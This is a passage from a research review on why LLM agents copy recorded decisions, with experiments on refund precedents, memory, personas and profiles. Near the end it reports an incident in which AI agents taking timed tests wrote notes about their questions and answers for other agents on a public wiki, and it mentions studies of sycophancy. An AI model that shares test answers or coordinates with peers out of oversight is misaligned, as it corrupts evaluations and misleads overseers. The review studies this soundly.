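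The experiment used paraphrases of nine public policies, such as Steam's rules for refunding games, and 65 requests that were close calls for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had approved each one in one, two or three of four tries without precedents. Each request came with three precedents, which were near-copies of it with a few details changed. In one request, a customer had played a game for three hours, an hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund, and complained that an update had removed its advertised online mode. DeepSeek approved this request in none of six tries when all three precedents ended in "Decision: DENY", and in all six tries when they ended in "Decision: APPROVE".

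Across the 65 requests, switching the three decisions from DENY to APPROVE raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points. In GPT-5.6 Luna, the same switch raised the rate by 32.7 points on the same requests. In Claude Haiku 5.5, the rate rose by 30.9 points on a separate set of invented policies.

The facts of the precedents had the opposite effect. Each request had one set of precedents whose facts justified approval and another whose facts justified denial. Yao and colleagues showed each set with approvals, with denials, or with no decisions. The table gives DeepSeek's approval rates.

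| Decision shown on all three precedents | Facts justify approval | Facts justify denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

When the precedents showed no decisions, those that deserved approval lowered the approval rate by 26.2 points compared with those that deserved denial. A request involving three hours of play probably looks weaker beside three cases with less than two hours. A token-context effect can't easily explain this, because these precedents contained no decision to copy. DeepSeek also wasn't simply applying the rules better, because the effect was about as large for requests human annotators would have approved as for those they would have denied.

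DeepSeek approved 55.1 per cent of requests without any precedents, but only 44.1 per cent after reading three correct approvals. The recorded decisions strongly encouraged approval, but the facts of the cases discouraged it even more. Someone who compared only the two approval rates would wrongly conclude that the model does the opposite of what its record shows.

In a separate run, Yao and colleagues replaced the precedents with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Switching the decisions raised approvals by 9.0 points, which was barely distinguishable from zero, compared with 42.7 points for near-copies of the request itself. The word "APPROVE" appeared three times in both versions, so its presence alone seems to explain only about a fifth of the effect. The facts still had most of their effect, at −22.3 points compared with −29.0.

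Similar cases could have a stronger effect because the agent follows precedent or because it copies the most similar passage, and the same ambiguity affects the history swap by Tian and colleagues. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would need some precedents that share the request's wording but fall under a different rule, and others that fall under the same rule but use different words.

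The effect lets mistakes spread, whatever its mechanism. When Yao and colleagues reversed a random quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases, DeepSeek's new decisions moved 18.3 points towards the errors. Showing the past cases without their decisions reduced the shift to 2.9 points.

### The same precedents in another kind of message

Yao and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the same precedents in a user's message, in its own earlier reply or in the result of a database search. Switching the decisions raised approvals by 43.4, 46.3 and 40.8 points respectively. They detected no difference among the three, but the data don't rule out a gap of up to 16 points between the model's own reply and the search result.

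The experiment changed who delivered the precedents, but not who had acted. All three versions introduced the precedents as "Similar past cases (from the database)", and none named the person or agent who had decided them. Even when the list appeared in the model's own turn, the model was only passing on cases from elsewhere. The result suggests that the type of message matters little by itself, but it doesn't show whether authorship matters, so it can't separate imitation from self-consistency.

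Yao and colleagues also tested decisions that DeepSeek had actually made. Within a single conversation, the model first decided three clear-cut requests, either all approvable or all deniable, and then a borderline one. It approved the borderline request 9.4 points less often after its own three approvals than after its own three denials, though this difference could be due to chance. Self-consistency alone would have made it approve the borderline request more often after the approvals.

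However, the facts of the earlier cases may have hidden some self-consistency. The published figures imply that when the precedents came from a different request and carried the correct decisions, the approval rate was about 7 percentage points lower after three approvals than after three denials, because the facts outweighed the decisions. DeepSeek's own decisions therefore had about the same effect as decisions from a database. The comparison is rough because the model's own cases were more clear-cut and covered only five of the nine policies.

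An agent can also repeat an action it never took, if someone writes that action into its history. In *Experience Rot* (2026), agents used a tool after reading a record of an earlier task, written by the researchers. When the record included a step that checked the saved entry, agents checked their own first entry in 84 per cent of runs, compared with 17 per cent when the record lacked that step. The text was enough to produce the match, but the agents may have treated the earlier task as their own, so self-consistency could also explain it.

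### Records rewritten as advice

Memory systems often turn an agent's past actions into general rules and remove the actions. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) compared such rules with the recorded actions in three open models and three kinds of text-based task: household chores, online shopping and school science. The agents practised over ten rounds, then attempted new tasks.

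| What the agent kept from practice | Success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of its actions and their outcomes | 53.5% |
| Rules drawn from those records | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary rules written for a task when useful | 59.9% |

In the last version, the prompt told the agent to use past records "as evidence" and to treat the temporary rules "as guidance". Wang and colleagues suspect that stored rules did worse because a mistaken rule leads to mistaken actions, which become the evidence for another mistaken rule. They found that rules developed from earlier rules associated with poor results were more likely to be associated with poor results themselves, but a run of difficult tasks could produce the same pattern.

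We can't tell from the experiment which form agents copy more, because Wang and colleagues measured success, not how often agents repeated a recorded action. Each agent also built its memory from its own practice, so the four versions contained different experiences. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026) kept the experience the same by giving agents one past run either in full or rewritten for the new task. The rewritten version raised success to 62.3 per cent and used about half as many tokens. Rules or summaries are therefore not worse than records in general, and they may work well when written for the task at hand.

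An example in *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether an agent repeats the action. An agent had to find an alarm clock, and its recorded first move was to go to a desk. Without a memory of that run, it gave "go to" a probability of 0.835. A memory that presented going somewhere as the next step made that choice more likely, but a memory that presented it as already done made the agent look around instead. If seeing the words simply made the agent more likely to repeat them, both memories should have made "go to" more likely. The meaning of the record outweighed any tendency to copy its words here, though one example can't show how common this is.

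### Controls for the words themselves

None of these experiments included all the controls needed to isolate the effect of the words. The table shows how an experimenter could add them to the refund log.

| Control | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, no actor | "Order 1182: refunded in full" in place of "Agent B refunded order 1182 in full" | Whether it matters that the record names an actor |
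| Paraphrase | "The customer got all her money back" | Whether the effect needs the exact words |
| Shuffled order | The same requests and decisions, paired at random | Whether it matters which requests the decisions belonged to |
| Action named but not taken | "The form offers three options: refund in full, partial refund, no refund" | Whether the words have an effect when nobody has acted |

The first version is the ghost control described earlier, and the model may still assume that somebody issued the refund. The paraphrase has a different weakness, which follows from the work of Feucht and colleagues. If a reworded log has the same effect as the original, the model may be responding to the recorded action or copying the meaning of the words. A smaller effect would be more informative, because it would show that part of the original effect depended on the exact wording.

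A log can be shuffled in two ways. Reordering its entries changes which decision is most recent, so it measures the effect of recency. Pairing the same decisions with different requests keeps every word and its frequency, but may put an approval next to a request that clearly deserved denial. This second shuffle should change the responses of an agent that follows precedent, but not those of an agent affected only by how often "approve" appears. It might also make the decisions look careless, which could lead the agent to discount the log.

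The fourth control tests most directly whether the words alone are enough to produce the effect. The form has to name the alternatives too, or the agent may take the single option as a hint about what the shop wants. It should also place the words where they would appear in a log. Gumaan's results suggest that a call in an error message has less effect than the same call in the agent's turn, so testing the words in a distant instruction might underestimate the effect they could have in a record.

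### Can token copying be imitation?

Suppose a refund agent approves more requests after reading a peer's approvals, and switching off its induction heads removes the increase. One could argue that the agent was only copying text, not imitating its peer. One could also argue that the result doesn't rule out imitation, because a language model has to imitate by some mechanism and copying tokens may be that mechanism, just as a child needs nerves and muscles to copy her father.

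Finding a copying mechanism doesn't by itself rule out imitation, since copying may be how the model imitates. But copying is imitation only if it changes with the source. If the agent would have copied "approve" just as readily from a printed form, it didn't matter that a peer had approved anything, so the match wasn't imitation.

To respond differently depending on who acted, a model needs some internal information about the source of the text. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, placed identical text in a model's own turn, a user's message or a system message, which usually contains the developer's instructions. Of 25 open models, 13 represented text in their own turn differently from the same text elsewhere, and seven of these could also identify the text as their own in their answers. One of the seven, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the answer "you"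 a probability of 0.77 for text in its own turn and at most 0.07 for the same text elsewhere.

Li and colleagues then edited this internal mark in six of the seven models. When they gave text in a model's own turn the mark of a user's message, the model stopped identifying the text as its own. In several models, such edits also changed which role the model took in a guessing game, even though the task didn't ask who wrote the message. But when the models only had to report the last number in a message, they were right at least 93 per cent of the time, regardless of the turn or the edit. A model can therefore read content equally well from any source and still respond to it differently depending on the source.

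The other 12 models showed no such mark, so they may be less able to tell their own recorded actions from a peer's by message type alone. They might still be able to tell from a phrase such as "you approved this".

Information about the source can also affect whether a model uses what it reads. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) tested models on questions where the answer in the context competed with one learned in training. Models followed the context more when its source had high authority. Swapping the internal signal for authority between prompts closed 30 to 68 per cent of this difference, depending on the model. Imitation could work similarly if the signal for "another agent did this" controlled how strongly the model copied. However, this experiment concerned authority, and an authoritative source may be more likely to be right.

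A test of whether the source matters should change as few words as possible. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) has a useful format, in which one line identifies the speaker and the next quotes a statement that stays the same. In the refund log, the first line could name either Agent B or the agent itself as the one who decided. A third version could present the same lines as sample text that nobody had acted on.

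Suppose the agent approves 50 requests in 100 without a log, 80 with Agent B's log and 70 with the sample text. Then 20 of the 30 extra approvals come from the text itself, and the other ten depend on Agent B's name. Those ten could be imitation, even if induction heads produced all of them, as long as the name didn't also make the decisions seem more reliable. If the sample text also led to 80 approvals, none of the increase would be left for imitation to explain.

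## When is following a record only adaptation to a user or a persona?

If a record shows what a user chose, or what an agent did to that user's satisfaction, repeating those actions serves the user well. An agent that repeats them needn't be imitating anyone or staying consistent with itself, because it can learn from the record what the user wants. Experiments that show an agent one person's choices and then compare the agent's choices with that same person's can't rule this out. To rule it out, an experimenter has to show the agent decisions made for someone whose wants differ from the current user's.

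### Three forms of personalisation

Suppose the owner of the shop approved the refunds on days 33, 36 and 38 herself. The agent reads her decisions and approves the request made on day 34. It would have had the same reason to approve if she had told it she doesn't mind late returns.

An agent can personalise its answers by inferring a user's preferences from past choices. *FleetPilot* (2026) presents a method for fitting a model's answers to a user. It treats the user's history as a set of observations, not a complete account of what the user wants. Some observations will be irrelevant to the next request, and others will be out of date.

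Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, measured how much such a history helps. Shoppers in a survey repeatedly chose among four online stores with different delivery options and one physical store. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, then tried to match each shopper's later choices. It did so 42.8 per cent of the time with no information about the shopper, and 42.4 per cent with a basic profile that included age, education and preferred delivery methods. With seven of the shopper's own earlier choices, agreement rose to 52.4 per cent.

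Some of that rise did not depend on information about the individual, because predictions also improved, though by less, when the model was given the same example choices for every shopper. Those examples presumably reflected how people in general answer such a survey. *DRACULA* (2026) reports a similar result for agents that carry out research. Users preferred actions generated from their own earlier selections to generic ones, but only by a modest margin, because the generic actions already suited most people.

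An agent can also follow a profile held in memory, such as a note that "this shop is relaxed about late returns". Someone has already inferred this from the shop's record, so the agent can match the record without having read it. *Tailored to you* (2026) separates the two forms by telling a model to use the information supplied about a person but not to speculate further about them. To remove the log's influence on the refund agent, an experimenter has to delete both the log and any summary of it in the profile.

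A persona or instruction file, by contrast, describes the agent rather than the user. If the file contains the line "You are generous with customers", the agent will tend to approve late refunds week after week, and so will every other agent with the same file. An observer could mistake one agent's repeated approvals for self-consistency and the agreement between agents for imitation, although no agent has read a record. The file works much like a stable disposition, except that it is part of the context and an experimenter can edit it.

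### Finishing another person's auctions

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, gave agents half of a person's decisions and had them complete the rest. The task was to sell an item in each of 60 auctions. Before each one, the seller learned how many bidders there would be and set a reserve price between 0 and 100. If at least one bid reached the reserve price, the item sold for that price or the second-highest bid, whichever was larger.

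For each of three models from 2024 and 2025, Feng and colleagues paired 40 agents with 40 people who had played the same game. The agents read their partner's first 30 rounds, including prices, bids and profits, and then set prices for rounds 31 to 60. To compare an agent with its partner, Feng and colleagues used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = max over x of | F(agent, x) − F(person, x) |,

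where F(x) is the share of rounds in which the reserve price was x or lower. D is 0 if the two sets of prices have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

| Record the agent read | Instruction | Average distance from the person |
|---|---|---|
| None from the person | Maximise profit | 0.62 |
| The person's first 30 rounds | Replicate the person's strategy | 0.31 |
| The person's first 30 rounds | Maximise profit, with the record as a reference | 0.40 |
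| The person's first 30 rounds | Maximise profit, using auction theory and the record | 0.40 |

Agents free to reason for themselves ended up almost as close to their partners as agents told to copy, and the difference was not statistically significant. Two random samples of 30 prices from the same distribution would typically be about 0.2 apart, so even the distance of 0.31 is fairly small. Feng and colleagues conclude that human data can override both a model's default behaviour and guidance from theory.

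That conclusion is a little strong, because the agents lost almost nothing by following the person. People earned 32.8 points per round on average, while the models earned between 33.0 and 34.5 without a human record. The instruction made more difference in a second task, where agents ordered newspapers before knowing the demand. Agents told to maximise profit placed steadier orders and diverged more from their partners than agents told to copy. The models had ordered close to the best quantity without help, so they may have needed someone else's record less.

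The comparison with the no-record condition is also uneven. Agents without the human data set one price at a time and saw all their own earlier prices and results, while agents with the data wrote all 30 remaining prices in one reply. Some of the drop from 0.62 could come from this change in procedure. Agents that kept rereading their own prices may have stayed near them, which would have kept their prices away from those of their more erratic human partners.

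Even with a perfect baseline, the experiment could not separate imitation from personalisation, because each agent read only one person's record and Feng and colleagues then compared it with that same person. The agent may have copied the person as a fellow seller. It may have treated the person, called "the participant" in the prompt, as somebody whose choices it should predict or continue. It could also have taken the first 30 rounds for its own, because according to the prompt the agent was itself taking part in a 60-round experiment.

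Giving an agent a different person's record would help show whether it is only adapting to its user. Suppose an agent sets prices for a cautious seller but reads the history of a bold one. If it sets bold prices, adaptation to the cautious seller can't explain them, though the agent might still have learned from the record that bold prices are profitable.

### Profiles that fit and profiles that don't

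In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) varied whose information the model read. They studied sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user who should be corrected. This differs from repeating a recorded action, but the design is useful.

The study used 953 invented people, each with a one-paragraph profile and a long history of conversation with an assistant, and 3,298 messages, each written to suit one of these people. Fourteen models answered each message under 13 conditions. Some conditions added the profile of the person the message was written for, and one added the profile of someone as different as possible in age, gender, occupation, politics and race. Others added about 32,000 tokens of conversation from the same person, from the very different person, or from a series of maths, science and coding questions.

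| Added before the message | Change in unwarranted agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching profile | +7.0 |
| Profile of a very different person | +0.3 |
| Matching person's conversations | +1.7 |
| Very different person's conversations | +2.2 |
| Maths, science and coding questions | −1.5 |

The correct profile raised agreement but the wrong one had no detectable effect, so the extra text alone can't explain the rise. With conversation histories, however, a stranger's history raised agreement slightly more than the user's own, which adaptation to that particular user can't explain.

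Self-consistency might explain the result. The histories contained the assistant's replies as well as the person's messages, so a model that read any of them saw a long run of friendly chat in its own turns and may have continued in the same manner. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the related possibility that the style of the conversation matters more than whose it is. Varying the assistant's replies separately would have tested both ideas, but they did not do this.

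The models seem to have learned something about the person from the conversations. Adding the matching profile raised agreement by 2.8 points after a stranger's conversations but by only 1.8 points after the person's own, perhaps because these conversations had already supplied some of the profile's information.

In the comparison of profiles, the models received both kinds of profile as background to the current conversation, and nothing labelled the wrong one as a stranger's. The only sign of a mismatch was that the message didn't suit the profile. A matching profile also shares topics, and probably words, with a message written to suit it, so relevance may explain part of its effect. An experiment with a refund log should therefore state which shop each decision was for and keep the logged cases equally similar to the current one.

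Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, add a control for the form of the profile. They gave nine models randomly chosen personas and had another model compare their answers with and without a persona. In one test, the prompt assigned the model a stance written by GPT-4o, and the user strongly disagreed with it. Qwen3 235B's answer with a first-person persona was judged more open to the user's view than its answer without one in 84.5 per cent of pairs (50 per cent would mean no difference). The figure was 82.5 per cent with the persona rewritten in the third person, 83.5 per cent with it cut down to a few demographic facts, and exactly 50 per cent with a passage of similar length about Washington, DC.

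These personas had a clear effect even though they had no special connection with the topics, whereas the wrong profiles in the other experiment had almost no effect. This is probably because the experiments used different measures. Comparing pairs can reveal a slight but consistent change of tone, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only failures to correct the user.

Kelley and Riedl also found that the effect's direction depended on the model's role. Across the nine models, personas made answers more open to a user who disagreed in a debate. But when users asked for personal advice, the answer written with a persona was more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27 per cent of pairs. An agent acting as the shop's adviser might therefore use the same information differently from one acting as a colleague. An experimenter who changes the source of a log from "you" to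 "a colleague" should keep the agent's own role the same.

### Files that describe the agent

In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested persona files on 13 agents that spent a week among strangers on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. The agents used OpenClaw, a program that loads several text files at the start of each session, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, and AGENTS.md, which contains its operating rules.

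One agent kept the default settings. Four others had different personality files, four ran on different models, and four had different operating rules, which set how freely the agent could act and whether it kept a memory between sessions. The table gives the lowest and highest value in each group of four.

| What varied | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Communities joined in discussion |
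|---|---|---|---|
| Personality file | 9 to 261 | 0 to 23 | 4 to 9 |
| Model | 96 to 216 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 6 |
| Operating rules and memory | 66 to 93 | 5 to 19 | 4 to 11 |
| Nothing (default agent) | 92 | 8 | 8 |

Wilson and colleagues call personality the dominant influence, at least on length and style. But these figures are ranges, which don't measure how much of the variation each setting explains and depend heavily on which files and models the researchers picked. The agent that averaged nine words had instructions to speak rarely, and a milder set of personalities would have produced a narrower range. Each setting also had only one agent, so we can't tell how much two agents with identical files would have differed.

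The result still shows that a file's effect on an agent's behavior could easily be mistaken for a habit. An agent that reloads the same description at every session may keep behaving the same way regardless of its past actions, which could explain some of the inertia that other researchers have reported on Moltbook.

Comparing the agents with and without memory gives a rough test of whether past activity mattered. Among those that had to check each action before taking it, the agent with a memory posted in four communities and the one without posted in 11. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the agent without a memory could not form a habit of returning to the same places. But among the agents free to act on their own judgement, the difference was reversed, with the agent with a memory posting in eight communities and the one without in five, so the two comparisons together give little evidence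 either way.

An experimenter can test whether a refund agent is following its log or its persona file by removing each in turn. If the agent keeps approving refunds without the log but stops without the persona file, the approvals come from the persona.

### The same shop or a different one

Testing for personalisation in the refund example requires two clients. Suppose a firm handles refunds for two clothes shops, Marlow's and Finch's. The agent's instructions say that one shop wants late refunds approved when the excuse is reasonable and the other wants them refused, but not which is which. The agent has to decide whether to approve a late refund for Marlow's.

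Its log shows three approvals and a note that the shop concerned was happy with them. The experimenter varies whether the agent itself or a peer made the decisions, and whether they were for Marlow's or Finch's. The agent can infer that Marlow's is the lenient shop if the decisions were for Marlow's, and the strict one if they were for Finch's. The table gives the change each explanation predicts relative to having no log.

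| Explanation | Own decisions for Marlow's | Own decisions for Finch's | Peer's decisions for Marlow's | Peer's decisions for Finch's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Rise | Fall | Rise | Fall |
| Imitation | No change | No change | Rise | Rise |
| Self-consistency | Rise | Rise | No change | No change |
| Token-context effect | Rise | Rise | Rise | Rise |

Only the decisions for Finch's distinguish an agent that serves its client from one that copies a peer or repeats itself. The two act the same way in the Marlow's versions and in opposite ways in the Finch's versions.

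In practice, several effects may occur together. Suppose the agent approves 50 requests in 100 without a log, and the following numbers with one:

| | Decisions for Marlow's | Decisions for Finch's |
|---|---|---|
| Log names the agent itself | 82 | 58 |
| Log names a peer | 76 | 52 |

If the effects simply add up, each number is

50 + t + (s or i) ± p,

where t is the effect of the text itself, s is self-consistency, i is imitation, and p is personalisation, which counts as positive for Marlow's and negative for Finch's. The two columns differ by 24, so p is 12. The first row averages 70 and the second 64, which makes t + s equal to 20 and t + i equal to 14.

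The four versions aren't enough to separate the terms in those sums any further. The control described earlier, in which the log is presented as sample text, would supply the missing figure. If it led to 58 approvals, t would be 8, self-consistency 12 and imitation 6. A researcher who had tested only the peer's decisions for Marlow's would have seen a rise of 26 points and might have called all of it imitation.

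This calculation assumes that the agent adapts equally strongly in both directions. But an agent can see directly that Marlow's liked the approvals, while it has to infer from Finch's log that Marlow's is strict. If it never made that inference, personalisation could add 24 points in the first column and nothing in the second. The results in the table would be the same, but the estimates of t + s and t + i would fall to 8 and 2. The six-point gap between self-consistency and imitation would remain, because it comes from comparing logs for the same shop.

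The agent may also overlook the shop's name. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a retail test in which agents changed the wrong customer's account when a search returned that customer first. An agent that similarly mistook Finch's log for one from Marlow's would approve more refunds and look like an imitator, though it was trying to serve Marlow's. After the agent has decided, the experimenter should ask it which shop the log concerned.

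Precedent is still hard to separate from personalisation, because earlier decisions for Marlow's, unlike those for Finch's, have authority at Marlow's. Changing the new request would help separate the two. If a customer gave a quite different excuse, a lenient shop would probably still want leniency, but the old approvals would be weaker precedents.

A named peer may also seem to know the client better. If a colleague has handled Marlow's for years, following their decisions may be the best way to please Marlow's. The log should therefore record that the agent and the peer had the same instructions and the same experience with both shops. Even then, the agent may learn something from the approvals that applies to any client, such as which excuses tend to be genuine. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) describes a shared memory that stores such general experience separately from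 each user's preferences, but an ordinary refund log mixes the two. An agent that approves more refunds for Marlow's after reading a peer's work for Finch's could have learned from that experience without imitating the peer.

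## What do records of agents outside the laboratory show?

Agents outside the laboratory often write what is already visible around them. On one public wiki, the text on a page predicted well how the next agent would word its message. The cause is much harder to establish because nobody ran a source swap or a history swap. The agents also often shared a task and probably a model, which can make their messages alike even if no agent influences another.

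### Copying on a public wiki

In May and June 2026, thousands of short-lived AI agents made about 15,000 edits to a small group of German wikis while taking timed tests. Many wrote about their questions and answers in notes for other agents with the same task. OpenAI acknowledged in September that the agents were its own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026).

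In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) followed 1,201 usernames that had written on at least one page about a test task. Each new arrival had to choose a page to write on, a name for itself and how to word its message. The archive holds the full text of every page after every saved edit, so De Marzo and colleagues could reconstruct what an agent could have seen before choosing, namely the page itself and a list of the latest edits across the wiki (the "feed"). In all three choices, the probability that an agent took an option was close to that option's share of what was visible.

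A page that held a fifth of the last 100 lines of the feed had about a one-in-five chance of being where the next agent wrote.

Agents' choice of page depended more on how many lines the page had in the feed of recent edits than on how many agents had written on it before. Pages with many recent edits have usually had many writers too, but De Marzo and colleagues could separate the two effects because old edits drop off the feed. A page with many past writers may therefore have no lines left in it, while a new page with only a few writers may have many. Among pages with similar numbers of past writers (3 to 11), agents were about eight times as likely to choose a page with ten lines in the feed as one with a single line. Among pages with similar numbers of lines (3 to 8), the chance of being chosen rose by a factor of about 2.3 once a page had a few writers, then stayed level up to fifty.

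A simulation in which agents had no preference for popular pages gave results similar to the wiki's. Each simulated agent opened a new page 26 per cent of the time, the rate in the archive, and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 in the feed. At least 20 usernames gathered on 2.8 per cent of the simulated pages, compared with 3.1 per cent of pages on the wiki. A few simulated pages became crowded because each edit put a page back at the top of the feed.

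The same proportions could arise without copying, though. Suppose a fifth of the agents running one evening have questions about OECD statistics. They write about a fifth of the recent edits, all on an OECD page. The next agent has a one-in-five chance of getting an OECD question, and if it does, it goes to that page because of its task. Comparing pages with equal numbers of past writers doesn't rule this out, because the feed still reflects which tasks are running now. The wiki had 679 task pages for only 41 families of tasks, so the task can't fully explain the match, but it could explain a good part of it.

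The agents built their names from a small stock of pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contained 4,128 pieces, but only 256 distinct ones. If 20% of the last 30 names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it. When De Marzo and colleagues fitted the last 30 names and the 30 before those together, the coefficients were 0.83 and 0.19, so the older names added little. The names of agents that had already written on the newcomer's first page predicted its name better than the feed did (0.64 against 0.37).

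De Marzo and colleagues treat these changes as fashions, in which the winners stand out only because somebody used them first. That seems too strong for some of the pieces. "OECD" became common on 20 June, but it also names a source of questions, so more agents may have had OECD tasks that day. Agents on the same page are especially likely to share a task, which might be why the page predicted names so well. "Scout" is a more convincing example of a fashion because no task obviously calls for it.

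### Visible words and the model's own habits

For wording, De Marzo and colleagues chose 17 conventions in which two forms competed. Two were names coined on the wiki, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of questions. Seven were pairs of near-synonyms, such as "relay" and "bridge", and eight were typographic habits, such as "CONFIRMED" and "confirmed". They modelled the probability of writing form A as

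P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ.

Here ρ is the share of form A among the uses already on the page, or among the last 30 uses elsewhere if the page has neither form. μA is the probability that an agent writes A when every visible use is B, and μB is the probability that it writes B when every visible use is A. De Marzo and colleagues call μA and μB floors.

Take A to be "CONFIRMED". Agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote the capitals 14 per cent of the time, so μA is 0.14. The two floors added up to 0.28 on average for typographic habits, so suppose μB is 0.14 as well. If six of the eight uses on a page are in capitals, ρ is 0.75 and

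P(A) = 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.75 = 0.68.

The predicted chance of capitals is 14 per cent if none of the visible uses are in capitals and 86 per cent if all are. It is as if the agent copies one of those uses at random 72 per cent of the time and otherwise writes what it would have written anyway.

The floors measure the model's own habit because they apply when there is nothing on the page to copy. An agent that writes "CONFIRMED" on a page full of "confirmed" must have got the capitals from somewhere else, most likely from the way the model usually writes. In the terms used so far, this is a stable disposition. The floors added up to 0.23 for near-synonyms but only 0.09 for the coined names, as one would expect, since an agent is unlikely to hit on a term invented on the wiki without reading it. (A floor may also include some copying, if the agent had seen the other form on a different page.)

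If agents copy the page in front of them, conventions should become consistent within each page and diverge between pages. Two uses of the same convention were 19 percentage points more likely to agree if they were on the same page than if they were on different pages. The model produced a gap of 15 points.

### The page against the agent's own past

De Marzo and colleagues also compared imitation with self-consistency more directly than most experiments have. They looked for cases in which one form had earlier appeared under the agent's username but the other was more common on the current page. The agent followed the page 77 per cent of the time for near-synonyms, and about half the time for the coined names and typographic habits.

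The figure of 77 per cent needs a baseline before it can show that peers influence an agent more than its own record does. Suppose the majority form accounts for 85 per cent of the uses on a typical page, and the average floors are split equally between the two forms. An agent that followed the formula and ignored its own past would then write the majority form 77 per cent of the time for near-synonyms, 75 per cent for typographic habits and 82 per cent for coined names. The near-synonyms therefore show no sign of self-consistency. In the other two classes, agents kept their earlier form more often than the formula predicts, unless the majorities on those pages were very narrow.

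That extra persistence may be self-consistency, but as with the lenient and strict refund agents, something else could explain both the earlier and later actions. An agent that has written "1234" without a comma may be taking its numbers from a website that prints them that way. It would then probably write the next number without a comma too, even if its earlier edit had no influence. A history swap could show which explanation is right, but nobody can rerun these agents.

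Usernames also don't always identify a single agent. Several agents sometimes shared a generic name, so a form counted as an agent's own might have come from another agent, which would make self-consistency look weaker than it was. Agents could also rename themselves. If an agent returned to a page under a new name, its own earlier words would count as part of the page, and staying consistent with them would look like copying others. De Marzo and colleagues argue that renaming can only weaken the copying they measured, but returning under a new name could inflate it.

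Renaming may have been common. In *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, a separate analysis of the wiki, Lütje (2026) counts 1,140 names that took part in the coordination but estimates only about 876 test runs. The estimate is uncertain, and other methods give figures from 800 to 1,400.

Agents also tended to edit the same page several times in a row. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) took pairs of edits made close together on one page, counted how many came from different usernames, and compared this with the number expected by chance, estimated by shuffling the usernames at random. The real pairs came from the same username more often than the shuffled ones, so a page that an agent returns to may well contain a good deal of text the agent wrote.

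Murtuza's first attempt seemed to show the opposite, that different agents coordinated their edits, but the test would have given a "significant" result whatever the agents had done. The program had discarded every pair with matching usernames before the test began, so all 2,286,667 remaining pairs came from different usernames and no shuffle could produce a higher number.

### The reflection problem

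The economist Charles Manski described the general difficulty in 1993. Members of a group may behave alike because they respond to one another's behaviour or characteristics, or because they share something else, such as a teacher. Manski called this the reflection problem because someone who sees a person and their mirror image move together can't tell from the movements alone which causes the other.

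A small calculation shows how bad the problem can be. Suppose each refund agent in a shop sets its approval rate partly by the average rate of all the shop's agents, m, and partly by the rate the shop's instructions suggest, z:

approval rate = βm + (1 − β)z,

where β is the weight it gives to the other agents. Averaging over all the agents gives m = βm + (1 − β)z, so m equals z for any β below 1. If the instructions suggest approving 80 per cent of requests, the agents will approve 80 per cent when they ignore one another completely (β = 0) and also when they mostly follow one another (β = 0.9). No number of shops would reveal β.

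The wiki's timestamps show which text came first, and an agent can't have copied text that nobody had written yet. But the earlier agents and the newcomer may still have written the same thing because of a common cause, such as having the same task.

Copies of one model make the problem worse because they also share habits. If every copy has an 80 per cent chance of writing "relay" rather than "bridge", two copies that have never read each other's work will still choose the same word 68 per cent of the time. Lütje names shared habits as an alternative explanation for the coordination on the wiki, and also suggests that the agents may have converged because their prompts all contained the same few building blocks.

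Shared habits alone would produce as much agreement between pages as within them, so they can't explain the 19-point gap. Shared habits combined with different tasks might explain it, if agents with questions about one data source gathered on one page and picked up that source's terms and number formats, while agents on another page used another source. The coined names are the best evidence against this explanation, because there is no obvious reason why a task about one set of statistics should favour "R4" and a task about another "#4", unless the prompts named the rounds differently.

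Knowing what each agent had read would narrow the possibilities. De Marzo and colleagues had no record of this, so they measured exposure to text, not attention to it. The wiki's operator has since published a log of page requests, which Lütje analysed. For 1,034 of the 1,140 coordinating names, the log shows a request for some content before anything was written under that name. It also contains about 1.6 million searches over four months, although De Marzo and colleagues had assumed that agents did not use a search function. Some of those searches may have come from other visitors, but an agent that searched for its topic could have found the right page without the feed.

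Lütje then examined newcomers whose first page contained none of the shared coordination markers. Among those that adopted a marker, 40.2 per cent had earlier requested another page that contained one, compared with 31.7 per cent of those that didn't adopt one. Lütje at first took this as a sign that markers had spread from agent to agent, but withdrew the claim. Agents more inclined to coordinate might both visit such pages and use markers, and whether a request could be linked to a name depended on what the agent did. A request also doesn't prove that the page arrived or that the agent used it.

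Even if the wiki's text influenced later agents, the influence could be a token-context effect rather than imitation. An agent may also write "R4" so that others will understand it, which is a good reason to match a page's wording regardless of who wrote it.

### Did the models already know the game?

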